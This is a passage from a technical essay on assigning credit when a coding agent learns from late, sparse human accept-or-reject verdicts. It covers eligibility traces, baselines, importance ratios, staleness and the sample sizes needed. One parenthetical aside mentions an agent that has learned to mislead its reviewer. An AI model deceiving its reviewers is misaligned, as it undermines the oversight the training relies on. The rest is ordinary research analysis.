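| Advantage | How much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour | Multiply it by the action's score |

They argue that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy when feedback is read as reward, because it ignores the discount γ on later rewards. In their example, one path gives a reward of 4 and then 10, and the other gives 10 at once and then nothing. Without discounting, the first path is worth 14. With γ = 0.5 it is worth only 9, so the agent should take the second, but COACH still settles on the first.

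That argument applies to COACH when λ is near 1. With λ = 0.5, the trace passes back half of the later 10, and the first path gets a credit of 9, as it should. Shah and colleagues reply that λ can't fully replace γ, because the discounted goal also requires smaller updates for steps late in the episode.

For a coding agent trained without discounting, the danger is reversed. The first path really is worth 14, but any λ below 0.6 gives it less credit than the second, and the agent learns the worse path. Advantage feedback doesn't have this problem. Under the current policy, later advantages average to zero whatever the agent did earlier:

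$$\mathbb{E}\left[A(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \mid s_t, a_t\right] = 0 \quad \text{for } k > 0$$

A short trace is safe if the person judges each action relative to the agent's usual behaviour, because dropping earlier actions then removes only noise. It is unsafe if the person only reports the outcome.

Shah and colleagues propose a variant called E-COACH, or episodic COACH. It removes λ, so the trace never fades, and multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ. They prove that under the reward and advantage readings, its average update follows the gradient of the expected discounted return. It can therefore reach a local optimum, though the proof doesn't rule out stopping at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the policy isn't locally optimal. Under the correctness reading, they assume that E-COACH gets close to the best policy for collecting correctness marks, and prove only that this policy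 is also close to the one the trainer wanted.

The proofs require feedback at every step that exactly matches one interpretation of the feedback, and they don't account for reaction delay. The experiments used computed rather than human feedback, in a ten-by-ten grid. For a single verdict with γ = 1, E-COACH gives every turn the same credit, as most trainers already do, so it doesn't help find turn 30.

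The correctness reading can fail when people label individual turns, because the proof adds up marks over an endless run and agent tasks end. Suppose an agent is one step from finishing. Finishing earns one mark, but stepping back and then taking two correct steps forward earns two. An agent that maximizes its undiscounted total will therefore put off finishing. The simple remedy is to apply each correctness mark only to its own turn, with no trace.

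### Reading accept or reject

A maintainer's verdict on a pull request is best treated as a single reward at the end of the episode. Treating a rejection as a judgment of correctness would mark all 200 turns as wrong. Treating the verdict as an advantage would assume that the maintainer had compared the change with the agent's usual work, which they may never have seen. An agent whose changes were always rejected would then have an average advantage of zero, even though a rejection is not neutral.

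Someone who uses the same agent every day is more like the dog trainers, and may accept a mediocre change from an agent that used to produce worse ones. The dog experiment looked at single steps and used a slider, so it is hard to say how strong this effect is for whole episodes.

A trainer turns a reward into an estimated advantage by subtracting a baseline. If acceptance scores 1, rejection scores 0, and reviewers accept 60% of changes, a baseline of 0.6 lowers the mean square of the credits from 0.6 to 0.24. If the feedback is already an advantage, its average is near zero, so subtracting that average does little. Subtracting a baseline is therefore safer when it is unclear whether the feedback is a reward or an advantage.

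The baseline should be the acceptance rate for comparable tasks, measured on other episodes so that a verdict can't cancel itself out.

The baseline should use only what was known before the agent acted, such as the type of request and the identity of the reviewer. It shouldn't use the size of the finished change, because the agent chose it. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of small changes and 40% of large ones. A separate baseline for each size would cancel the difference, and the agent would get no credit for keeping its changes small.

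Missing verdicts need to be handled separately. Knox and Stone made no update when the trainer was silent, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention. If someone training a coding agent records its unreviewed changes as 0, subtracting a baseline of 0.6 makes each one count as a rejection.

Reviewers may also become stricter. Knox and Stone conjectured that trainers expect more as an agent improves, but didn't test it. Suppose a reviewer's acceptance rate falls from 60% to 40% only because their standard has risen. A baseline left at 0.6 makes every credit 0.2 too low. If all the episodes come from the current policy, this only adds a little noise, raising the mean square of the credit from 0.24 with a correct baseline to 0.28.

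Mixing old and new episodes can mislead training when the reviewer has become stricter. Suppose the agent used method X when the reviewer was lenient and now uses method Y, which is better. The pooled record shows X accepted 60% of the time and Y 40%, so training on it would push the agent back toward X. Using a separate baseline for each period removes this error, but also removes any evidence from comparing the periods. Only episodes of both methods from the same period can then show which is better.

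A falling acceptance rate doesn't reveal whether the reviewer has become stricter or the agent has become worse. One check is to mix a few old changes in with the new ones, without labelling them, and see whether the reviewer still reaches the same verdicts. (A reviewer whom the agent has learned to mislead is a separate problem.)

### When the reviewer gives a reason

COACH uses the same lag for every piece of feedback. If a verdict comes with a written reason, the trainer can choose a lag for that verdict. The comment "this cache is never cleared" refers to turn 30, so the trainer can start the trace there, 170 turns before the end, and assign no blame to later turns.

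Sometimes the comment could refer to more than one turn. The agent chose the cache at turn 30, but it might have edited the same file at turn 90 and missed the chance to add a clearing step. TAMER's probabilities suggest a way to handle this. If c_k is the probability that the comment refers to turn k, the credit for turn t is

$$\hat{A}_t = (R - b) \sum_{k=t}^{T} c_k\, (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}$$

where R is the verdict and b is the baseline. With no comment, c_T = 1, and this is the ordinary trace from the end of the episode. The table shows the credit for a rejection with b = 0.6, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95:

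| Turn | No comment | Comment refers to turn 30 | 70% turn 30, 30% turn 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.0001 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| 30 | −0.0001 | −0.60 | −0.43 |
| 90 | −0.002 | 0 | −0.18 |
| 200 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Turn 20 gets a lot of blame only because it came shortly before the fault. If the comment clearly identifies the turn, λ should be near zero for that verdict.

This rule can introduce its own bias, because reviewers often explain rejections but may have little reason to explain acceptances. Choosing a cache would then get heavy blame whenever a reviewer complained about it and almost no credit when a change with a cache was accepted, so the agent would choose a cache less often even if that choice usually works. To reduce this bias, the trainer could ask reviewers to name a decisive turn for some acceptances too. Alternatively, the trainer can keep giving every turn equal credit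 for the verdict and use the comment as a separate correctness mark on the turn it refers to.

It would be useful to know how far back the relevant decision usually lies. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring this. Its FeedbackTrace collection contains 100 real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done and annotators identified the decision behind the objection. But the paper doesn't report the distance between the two, and any figure calculated from these sessions would be too low for general use, because the evidence for the decision had to come after the user's most recent request. The collection also excludes sessions with a second qualifying decision, so it is little help in estimating how often a bad outcome has several causes.

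The paper shows that the decision is hard to find from the log alone. Eight language models read the sessions up to the objection and had to name the one decision that the user most needed to check. Given the plain log, they cited at least one piece of the annotators' evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. For the three models tested by length, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

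The task isn't trivial even for a model that can see the objection. When Sun and colleagues built the collection, such a model drafted the evidence for each session, and human reviewers left only 64 of its 100 selections unchanged. A trainer can therefore let a model propose which turn a comment refers to, but a person should check the proposal before it changes the credit, which is little work for a few dozen verdicts.

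## Learning from verdicts that are late and few

By the time a late verdict arrives, the model may have changed so much that it would no longer produce the work under review.

### Correcting for a policy that has changed

The policy-gradient update needs episodes from the policy that the trainer is updating. If an older version produced them, the trainer can restore the right average by multiplying each episode's credits by the importance ratio of the whole episode:

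$$\rho_{1:T} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The probabilities of the environment's replies cancel out because they don't depend on the policy. The correction works only if the old policy gave a nonzero probability to every action the current policy might take.

Over 200 turns, this product can become very large or very small. If the current policy is 2% more likely to take each action, the ratio is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If it is 2% less likely, the ratio is about 0.018. At 600 tokens per turn, either change amounts to about 0.003% per token. If one episode in a batch of 30 has a ratio of 52 and the other 29 have ratios of 0.018, that one episode carries 99% of the weight.

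Those figures assume that the ratios for every turn shift in the same direction, as they might if the episode follows a way of working that the model has since adopted. If the ratios vary independently between 1.02 and 0.98, their product usually stays between about 0.75 and 1.33. But if each ratio is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8, the mean square of the product is 1.04²⁰⁰, or about 2,550, so thousands of old episodes are needed to provide as much information as one new one.

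### What clipping and trace cutting lose

Trainers rarely use the full product of token ratios. PPO and GRPO instead clip each token's ratio separately. If training has made the choice of cache 25% less likely since the episode, its ratio is 0.75, which is below the usual lower limit of 0.8. The late rejection therefore has no direct effect on that choice, even if the earlier change was a side effect of training on something else.

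In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2025), Li, Elmahdy and colleagues work with turns instead, giving every token in a turn the geometric mean of the turn's token ratios. They report that this, together with a rule that damps updates when clipping is frequent, prevented the collapses they saw with ordinary PPO and GRPO on search tasks. But the mean doesn't measure how much the turn's probability has changed. If a 600-token turn has become 20% more likely, its geometric mean is only 1.0003.

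Retrace, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2016 for learning action values, shortens the trace wherever the policies disagree. A similar rule for the credits here is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} \left( \prod_{i=t+1}^{k} \lambda \min(1, \rho_i) \right) \delta_k$$

where ρ_i is the ratio for turn i, and the score of turn t still needs a ratio of its own. No ratio above 1 can enlarge the credit, so the product can't explode. It can still shrink. With γ = λ = 1 and a ratio of 0.98 at every turn, the choice at turn 30 keeps 3% of the verdict.

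The rule also loses credit when the policy has hardly changed overall. If half of the 170 later turns have a ratio of 1.02 and half have 0.98, the product is 0.97, but the rule counts only the decreases and keeps 18% of the credit. That is like an extra decay factor of 0.99 per turn. A good critic can make up for the loss. With no critic, the credit is lost, and capping the whole product once is better than capping every turn.

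All of these methods need the probabilities from the time of the episode. Training can fail without them, as Pan (2026) found in *Probe the Harness*. Pan trained a small model on school mathematics, using answers from a copy of the model that was refreshed only every 96 updates. In the runs meant to use PPO's clipping, the software calculated the "old" probabilities with the current model, so every ratio was 1 and nothing was clipped. Accuracy peaked at 73 to 74% and then fell, ending between 10% and 28% in the three runs. When Pan used the probabilities saved at sampling and capped each token's weight at 2, the runs ended at 76 to 79%.

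### How much staleness training tolerates

With a refresh every 64 updates, Pan's uncorrected runs ended at 74 to 78%, close to the corrected ones. When the interval was 96 updates, staleness ruined training.

The limit depends on the learning rate as well as the number of updates. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two Llama models on mathematics without any special correction for staleness. Training was stable when the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and it collapsed at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval at the stability limit therefore required halving the learning rate. Some runs improved before they collapsed, so early improvement doesn't show that a setting is safe.

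The threshold doesn't carry over to other setups. Pan's uncorrected runs at 64 updates had a product 80 times the largest stable value in the main Llama tests, yet none collapsed within their 100 updates.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, went much further and refreshed the data only every 1,024 updates. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, using each run's best checkpoint:

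| Model | Refresh every 4 updates | Every 1,024, ordinary clipping | Every 1,024, modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |

Ordinary clipping lowered scores by 4 to 9 points because it discarded so many tokens. Loosening the limits from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored fast early learning, but training later collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to failed responses containing a token that the current model would almost never write. Removing only those tokens didn't help, because the damage came from the tokens after them. The later tokens' own ratios looked normal, although the current model would hardly ever have reached that point. The product of the earlier ratios would show this, but GRPO leaves it out.

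Their default remedy drops a whole failed response if any token's ratio falls below one in ten thousand. On a rejected 120,000-token episode, that could easily discard the only verdict. A narrower version they tested, which drops only what follows the unlikely token, also kept training stable. It would keep the training signal for turn 30 as long as the unlikely token came later.

Other results are mixed. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports lower accuracy for all three algorithms tested when the number of updates per batch of data rose from 4 to 16. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), training on fresh data eventually did better than training on older data at the same batch size. *RLAX* (2025) describes a large run that accepted data up to 32 updates old without slower learning per step, but warns that the tolerable limit depends on the workload. All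 these experiments used rewards that arrive automatically. A trainer who expects next-day verdicts could withhold the rewards on such tasks for a day and check whether training still works.

### Late verdicts are not a random sample

*DORA* (2026), which describes a training system, reports that fresh responses passed 58.9% of the time and responses one model version old passed 55.6%. The gap almost vanished among problems of similar difficulty, so staleness probably caused little of it. Harder problems led to longer responses, which were more likely to finish after a model update.

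Human verdicts have a similar bias. In the pull requests that Qi and colleagues studied, rejections typically took about a day and merges about an hour. A trainer who discards verdicts that take more than a day to arrive would lose about half of the rejections and probably far fewer of the acceptances. The acceptance rate among verdicts received so far on today's episodes is also too high to use as a baseline, so it is safer to calculate the baseline from episodes old enough for nearly all of their verdicts to have arrived.

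### Verdicts that don't match one episode

A maintainer may write only that this week's changes were poor. Theorists have studied a simpler version of this problem using bandits, learning problems in which each choice earns a reward but doesn't affect later choices. In a 2018 paper on delayed, aggregated and anonymous feedback, Pike-Burke and colleagues gave the learner only the total reward that arrived in each round, not which choices had earned it. They proved that a learner given the average delay can do nearly as well as one whose late rewards are labelled with the choices that earned them. It repeats each choice many times in a row, so that most of the rewards arriving come from that choice.

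The same approach works for batches of reviews. Suppose a reviewer reports only how many of four changes were acceptable. If the agent decided at random in each episode whether to use a cache, the total gives about as much information about caching as one verdict matched to its episode, because the other three outcomes add noise. If all four changes used a cache, or none did, comparing batches loses no information. A team could therefore run one version of an agent for a week before switching to another. This would show which version was better, but it couldn't find the fault at turn 30. Putting an episode identifier in every pull request takes little work and avoids most of the problem.

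A second verdict on the same episode should replace the first. With a baseline of 0.6, if a maintainer merges a change and later reverts it, the credit should go from +0.4 to −0.6. A trainer who has already used the first verdict can apply the difference, −1.0, with a new importance ratio.

### How many reviews it takes

Even prompt, matched verdicts may be too few. Suppose an action raises the rejection rate from 30% to 50%. The number of episodes needed with the action, and again without it, is

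$$n = \frac{\left(z_1\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_2\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.5, and p̄ is their average. Setting z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The result is 3.72/0.04, or 93 episodes with the action and 93 without.

That is for one action, chosen in advance, which the agent takes half the time. The table shows some harder cases, with the time needed if a reviewer judges five changes each working day:

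| Case | With the action | Without it | Weeks of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% against 50% | 93 | 93 | 7 |
| Same effect, testing 50 actions | 204 | 204 | 16 |
| Same effect, action in one episode in ten | 50 | 450 | 20 |
| Same effect, rare action and 50 tests | 106 | 954 | 42 |
| 45% against 55% | 392 | 392 | 31 |

The tests of 50 actions use a threshold of 0.1% instead of 5% to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%. In seven weeks, a model that changes every five hours goes through about 250 versions, so the few verdicts available are soon out of date.

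With 30 verdicts, split evenly between episodes with and without an action, a trainer could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in rejections from 30% to about 80%. This assumes that the episodes are otherwise comparable. If the agent mostly uses caches on difficult tasks, more reviews won't separate the effect of the cache from the effect of the task's difficulty.

A trainer can make an action slightly less likely without first proving that it is harmful. Policy-gradient training uses many weak signals at once, and their errors partly cancel. But with 30 verdicts and hundreds of possible actions, most of the update will be noise.

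### The theory of one label per episode

One way to use fewer verdicts is to assume something about how reviewers reach them. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, assume that every action in a given state has a fixed average reward and that the learner sees only the total for the episode. The learner estimates the separate rewards by least squares:

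$$\hat{r} = (D^\top D + cI)^{-1} D^\top y$$

Each row of D counts how often each action occurred in one episode, y lists the totals, I is the identity matrix, and c is a small constant that stabilizes the estimates when there is little data. For instance, if episodes with tests score 0.8 on average and otherwise similar episodes with tests and a cache score 0.5, the cache is worth −0.3. Thirty verdicts can't determine 120 such values, but they might give rough estimates of five such values.

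A model that predicts verdicts from finished episodes can learn from old episodes without importance ratios, which is useful when verdicts are late. It doesn't need the ratios because the chance that a reviewer accepts a particular change doesn't depend on how likely the current policy is to produce it. However, the reviewer's standards must stay the same, and the new policy's work must resemble the old policy's.

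Efroni and colleagues bound the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy. For S states, A actions, H steps and K episodes, regret grows at most as SAH√K if the learner already knows how the environment responds, and as S²A^{3/2}H^{3/2}√K for a practical algorithm that must learn this. To guarantee an average loss below a fixed number of points, K must therefore grow as H² in the first case and H³ in the second, partly because the total reward can itself be as large as H. They also warn that plain policy-gradient learning can need exponentially many episodes when good outcomes are hard to find. For example, if success takes 20 correct two-way choices in a row, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

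An accept-or-reject verdict isn't a sum of rewards. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assume instead that the probability of a good label is

$$P(y=1 \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w^\top\phi(\tau)}}$$

where φ(τ) is a list of d features describing the whole episode τ, and w holds their unknown weights. A feature can describe a combination, such as a cache with no clearing step, but the trainer has to include it in the list beforehand. Chatterji and colleagues also assume a finite set of states and a known limit B on the size of w.

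Their regret bound again grows with the square root of the number of episodes. With a fixed list of features, the number of episodes needed for a given average loss grows at most as H⁴. If every state and action has a separate feature at every step, the number of features also grows with H, and another term in the bound raises this to H⁷. A short list of features that doesn't depend on the turn number is therefore much safer for a 200-turn episode.

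Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extend this to several grades, with a separate set of weights for each. They assume the learner knows how the environment responds and that the episodes vary enough to identify the weights. Regret still grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, and H doesn't appear explicitly.

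However, the constants in this bound are so large that, with five grades and B = 1, it exceeds the largest possible regret until the learner has seen more than ten billion episodes, so it guarantees nothing before then. Elahi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use a much smaller uncertainty margin in their experiments. Their argument that grades are more informative than yes-or-no verdicts is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show that a five-point scale would reduce the number of reviews needed.

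### Whether step labels are worth the effort

Reviewers could judge every turn instead of the whole episode. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that this has less statistical advantage than people think. Their method also estimates step rewards from episode totals and then gives those estimates to an ordinary learning algorithm. For a policy π, the error in its estimated value is at most about

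$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of labelled episodes, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often π takes an action in some state and how often the policy that produced the log did.

Surprisingly, C compares individual steps. Earlier analyses often compared whole episodes, where ratios multiply as they do in importance weighting. Jia and colleagues avoid this because many episodes pass through the same state. An estimate might be too high for the steps before that state and too low for the steps after it, so that the errors cancel in one episode. But the errors show up in the totals of other episodes that have the same beginning and different endings.

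Their result rules out an exponential penalty for outcome labels under these conditions, but the penalty could still be large. The bound on the number of episodes needed grows as H³, where H is the number of turns, so 200 turns gives a factor of 8 million. Fewer episodes may be enough, but the bound doesn't show that 30 verdicts would suffice without step labels. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from flaws in current algorithms, but with so few reviews, a polynomial penalty could explain it just as well.

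The analysis assumes that a fixed policy produced all the episodes, that an episode's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the log covers what the new policy will do. Ordinary review doesn't reliably meet any of these conditions. The model changes between episodes, a cache may be harmful only if no later step clears it, and an agent that nearly always makes the same choice leaves little or no record of the alternatives.

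The biggest obstacle is the definition of a state. A language model's state is its entire history, so two episodes never share a state again after they diverge. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of steps then becomes coverage of whole episodes, and the exponential problem can return. A trainer could use a shorter description of the state, perhaps the task and the current contents of the repository. That might work for a reviewer who sees only the finished change, provided the description includes everything that affects the agent's next actions.

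Results are also mixed when the learner collects its own data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm whose bound is worse than that of a comparable method with step labels by only about a factor of H, which is 200 for the coding episode. But they also construct two-step problems, with d unknown reward parameters, in which a learner needs about d² episodes with step labels and exponentially many with outcome labels. They show that fitting a reward model and then exploring with it can fail no matter how long the learner runs, because it may never try the actions that would expose the model's mistakes.

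On a small project, the reviewer can name the faulty turn instead of labeling all 200. An accept-or-reject verdict provides at most one bit, while correctly naming the faulty turn provides up to log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. If the reviewer already knows why the change is bad, recording the reason may take a minute, much less than reviewing another change would.

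## Testing whether actions interact

The locality assumption makes a trace cheap to compute, because each action gets its credit without reference to the other actions. It combines three claims, any of which can fail while the others hold:

- Actions nearer the verdict matter more.
- An action's credit needs only its own record and one shared number.
- The contributions of separate actions add up to the verdict.

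An eligibility trace without decay doesn't assume that actions closer to the verdict deserve more credit. The assumption that each step's contribution adds up to the verdict matters most to methods that learn a separate reward for each step and predict the verdict from the total.

### Whether nearer actions matter more

To test the effect of distance, a trainer can return to one point in a logged episode, try several actions there, and let the agent finish the task several times after each. If the choice matters, the success rates will differ between the actions. Repeating this at early and late points shows how much the choices in each part of the episode affect success.

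In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) compared a critic's rankings of alternative actions with the results of such reruns, on simulated household tasks and online shopping. The rankings were less accurate for actions further from the end of the episode, and close to chance in the first third. A trainer who uses a short trace and leaves early credit to the critic may therefore be relying on it where it is least accurate. The result doesn't show that early actions matter less. Some of the decline may come from the test itself, because a few reruns will rank actions partly by luck if their success rates are similar.

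Studies of failed runs give more direct counterexamples. *DeFA* (2026), which describes a method for tracing agent failures, follows one error through a team of agents. One agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, a second compares two of the rankings at step 16, and at step 19 the team reports a count based on that comparison. The benchmark's annotators blamed step 16, since the last step only passed on a wrong answer. In *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026) object more generally that discounting by distance doesn't separate the steps that contributed from those that didn't.

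A trainer's own review comments are better evidence than either. For each comment that identifies a faulty turn, the trainer can count the turns from that turn to the end of the episode. If many faults lie more than 100 turns back, a half-life of 13 turns is too short for that project unless a critic shortens the delay.

### Two actions that do harm only together

Suppose an agent loads production credentials at turn 12 in half of its episodes. In a tenth of them, independently, it runs a clean-up script as its last action, at turn 180. Either action alone is harmless. Together they delete customer data, and the reviewer rejects the work. If a rejection scores −1 and an acceptance 0, and the two actions have probabilities p and q, the expected verdict and its slopes are

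$$J = -pq = -0.05, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = -q = -0.1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = -p = -0.5$$

A slope measures how fast the expected verdict changes as an action becomes more likely. The credentials have the smaller slope because the script follows them in only a tenth of episodes.

An undecayed trace recovers both slopes on average. A decaying trace multiplies the early slope by (γλ)¹⁶⁸, which is about 18% when γλ is 0.99 and 0.02% when it is 0.95. The next table shows the effect on training, assuming that each choice has its own adjustable log-odds and that the updates are small and follow the average. Training continues until the script's probability has fallen from 10% to 1%.

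| Decay factor | Slope for the credentials at the start | Episodes that still load production credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 16% |
| 0.99 | −0.018 | 44% |
| 0.95 | −0.00002 | 50% |

With a short trace, the agent learns to stop running the script but keeps loading the credentials. That may be the wrong habit to lose, because the script might be a useful way to remove test data, while production credentials make many other commands dangerous, such as a database migration the agent hasn't tried yet. On a project where the agent needs production access, dropping the script would be right. The decay factor assigns credit the same way in both cases, because it depends only on when each action happened.

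A better policy would still use both actions but never run the script while production credentials are loaded. A language model can learn this because its input at turn 180 normally includes turn 12. If q₁ is the probability of running the script after loading the credentials, and q₀ the probability otherwise, the expected verdict is −pq₁. At p = 0.5, its slope is −0.5 with respect to q₁ and zero with respect to q₀. The script runs right before the verdict, so the model can learn the distinction even with a short trace.

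Two things can prevent this. The same weights control the script in both situations, so some of the blame may carry over to the harmless one. And if the software around the model dropped the credentials when it shortened the early history, the later choice can't depend on them.

### Two choices that must agree

In another task, the agent decides at turn 20 whether to store times in UTC or in local time. At turn 150 it writes the code that reads them. The reviewer accepts the change, for a score of 1, only if the two choices match. If p and q are now the probabilities of choosing UTC at each point,

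$$J = pq + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 2q - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 2p - 1$$

When the choices are independent and both probabilities are 0.5, both slopes are zero. Half the changes pass whichever option the agent takes at turn 20, and the same is true at turn 150. An agent that always chose UTC would have every change accepted, but no decay setting helps the agent learn this, since any multiple of zero is zero. Random variation in training will eventually push one probability away from 0.5. At p = 0.6, for example, the slope for q is 0.2. The agent can then start to improve, but it may waste many verdicts first.

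The signal returns at once if the later choice can depend on the earlier one. Let q₁ be the probability of reading UTC when the agent stored UTC, and q₀ the probability of reading UTC when it stored local time. Then

$$J = p\,q_1 + (1-p)(1-q_0)$$

At even odds, the slope is +0.5 for q₁ and −0.5 for q₀, so the agent learns to match its earlier choice. The slope for p is still zero, which is correct because either format would work.

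### Redundant faults and later repairs

Sometimes either of two faults is enough for a rejection. Suppose the agent leaves a security hole at turn 40 in 90% of episodes and, independently, breaks an existing feature at turn 90 in 90% of episodes. Reviewers then accept only 1% of its changes. Eliminating one fault would raise that to 10%, so each has a slope of only −0.1, even though together they account for every rejection. The blame on each fault grows as the other becomes rarer, so learning is slowest at the start.

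In a repair, by contrast, a later action removes the harm of an earlier one. Suppose the agent chooses the uncleared cache at turn 30 and adds a line to clear it at turn 90. A critic's estimate of the chance of acceptance falls from 0.8 to 0.4 at turn 30 and returns to 0.8 at turn 90. The episode ends at turn 200, when the reviewer accepts the change. With γ = λ = 1, choosing the cache gets credit of +0.2 and adding the clearing line gets +0.6. With λ = 0.95, they get −0.38 and +0.40, so the shorter trace separates the fault from the repair. This works only because the critic's estimate changes at both turns. Without a critic, a single acceptance gives both actions credit of the same sign at any decay setting.

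*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) traces failures in multi-agent systems and discards errors that the agents later corrected. This makes sense for explaining a single failure, but a trainer would still want the agent to make fewer such errors, since it won't correct all of them.

### What an undecayed trace still gets right

An undecayed trace gives the correct average gradient in all of these cases. Let R(τ) be the verdict on an episode τ, and let it depend on the whole episode in any way at all. Then

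$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

The second step holds because the log-probability of an episode is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, plus terms for the environment's replies that don't depend on the model's weights. The sum of scores on the right is the undecayed trace at the end of the episode. The actions' contributions to the verdict don't have to add up for this step to hold.

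This holds in the credentials example. The two actions occur together in 5% of episodes, and only those episodes have a nonzero verdict, −1. The score for loading the credentials, with respect to p, is 1/p, or 2, so the average is 0.05 × (−1) × 2 = −0.1. The score for the script is 1/q, or 10, so the average is −0.5. Both averages match the slopes calculated above. An action's own score and the shared verdict are therefore enough to compute the average update.

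They aren't enough to explain one episode, because a rejection gives the same credit to the credentials, the script and every harmless turn. The average also takes time to emerge. In this example, the estimated slope for either action reaches twice its standard error after about 76 episodes, of which only about four end in rejection. That assumes reviewers never reject the work for any other reason.

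The correct average gradient can also lead away from the best policy when two changes have to happen together. Suppose reviewers accept 60% of changes that use an old data format throughout, all changes that use a new one throughout, and none that mix them. If the agent uses the new format for writing data with probability p and for reading it with probability q, independently,

$$J = 0.6(1-p)(1-q) + pq, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 1.6q - 0.6$$

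At p = q = 0.1, both slopes are −0.44, so training makes the new format even rarer. The slope for p turns positive only when q exceeds 0.375. If the agent had already learned to make the reading code use the same format as the writing code, the slope for p would be 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, and training would make the new format more common. That gain comes from the earlier choice, so a short trace without a critic would still learn it very slowly.

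Vasilaki, Frémaux and colleagues (2009), in *Spike-Based Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Space*, found a similar gap between the average and the single trial in a simulated rat that had to find a hidden platform in a pool. The combined activity of a ring of neurons set each direction the rat took. Neighbouring neurons in the ring excited each other and distant ones inhibited each other. With a policy-gradient trace, the rat learned the task within 20 trials if these connections were absent or weak, but failed if they were strong.

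The gradient formula still holds with strong connections, but it may need thousands of trials to average out the noise. In a single trial, the trace can have the wrong sign. If the neuron for "right" fires nine times and wins the vote, but its input would normally make it fire more than that, its trace is negative and a reward for turning right weakens it. A modified rule that favoured whichever neurons had fired most learned the task within 20 trials. The interactions here are between neurons making one decision, not between an agent's turns. Vasilaki and colleagues attribute the failure more to a mismatch between the trace and the way the network votes than to the connections themselves. A trainer who has few verdicts and needs large updates still faces the same practical problem.

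### Looking for interactions in the log

The simplest test is a two-by-two table of verdicts. Suppose a trainer has 200 reviewed episodes, and reviewers reject 20% of the work for unrelated reasons. The log might contain these rejections:

| | Ran the script | Didn't run it |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded production credentials | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| Didn't load them | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 |

If the effects added up, the script would raise the rejection rate by the same amount in both rows. The difference between the two increases is

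$$(0.9 - 0.2) - (0.2 - 0.2) = 0.7$$

with a standard error of about 0.17, which is strong evidence of an interaction. Comparing one action at a time would have been misleading. Reviewers rejected 55% of episodes with the script and 20% of those without it, but 27% with the credentials and 20% without, so nearly all the blame would have fallen on the script. In the time-zone example, such comparisons would show no effect of either choice.

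This test needs a lot of data. With 30 verdicts, the trainer would expect only one or two episodes to contain both actions. Even when all four combinations are equally common, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many episodes as detecting a single effect of the same size. For a difference of 20 percentage points, that means roughly 750 episodes instead of 186.

Whether two faults interact can also depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose reviewers reject 10% of episodes with neither fault, 30% with either one alone and 62% with both. If the effects add in probability, reviewers should reject 50% of episodes with both faults, so the 62% rate shows an interaction. If the effects add in log-odds, as in the logistic model that Chatterji and colleagues use, the model predicts 62% and there is no interaction. The trainer should test on the scale that the credit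 rule assumes.

Neither scale corrects for differences between tasks. The agent may load production credentials mainly for risky jobs, so the trainer should compare episodes of the same kind of task.

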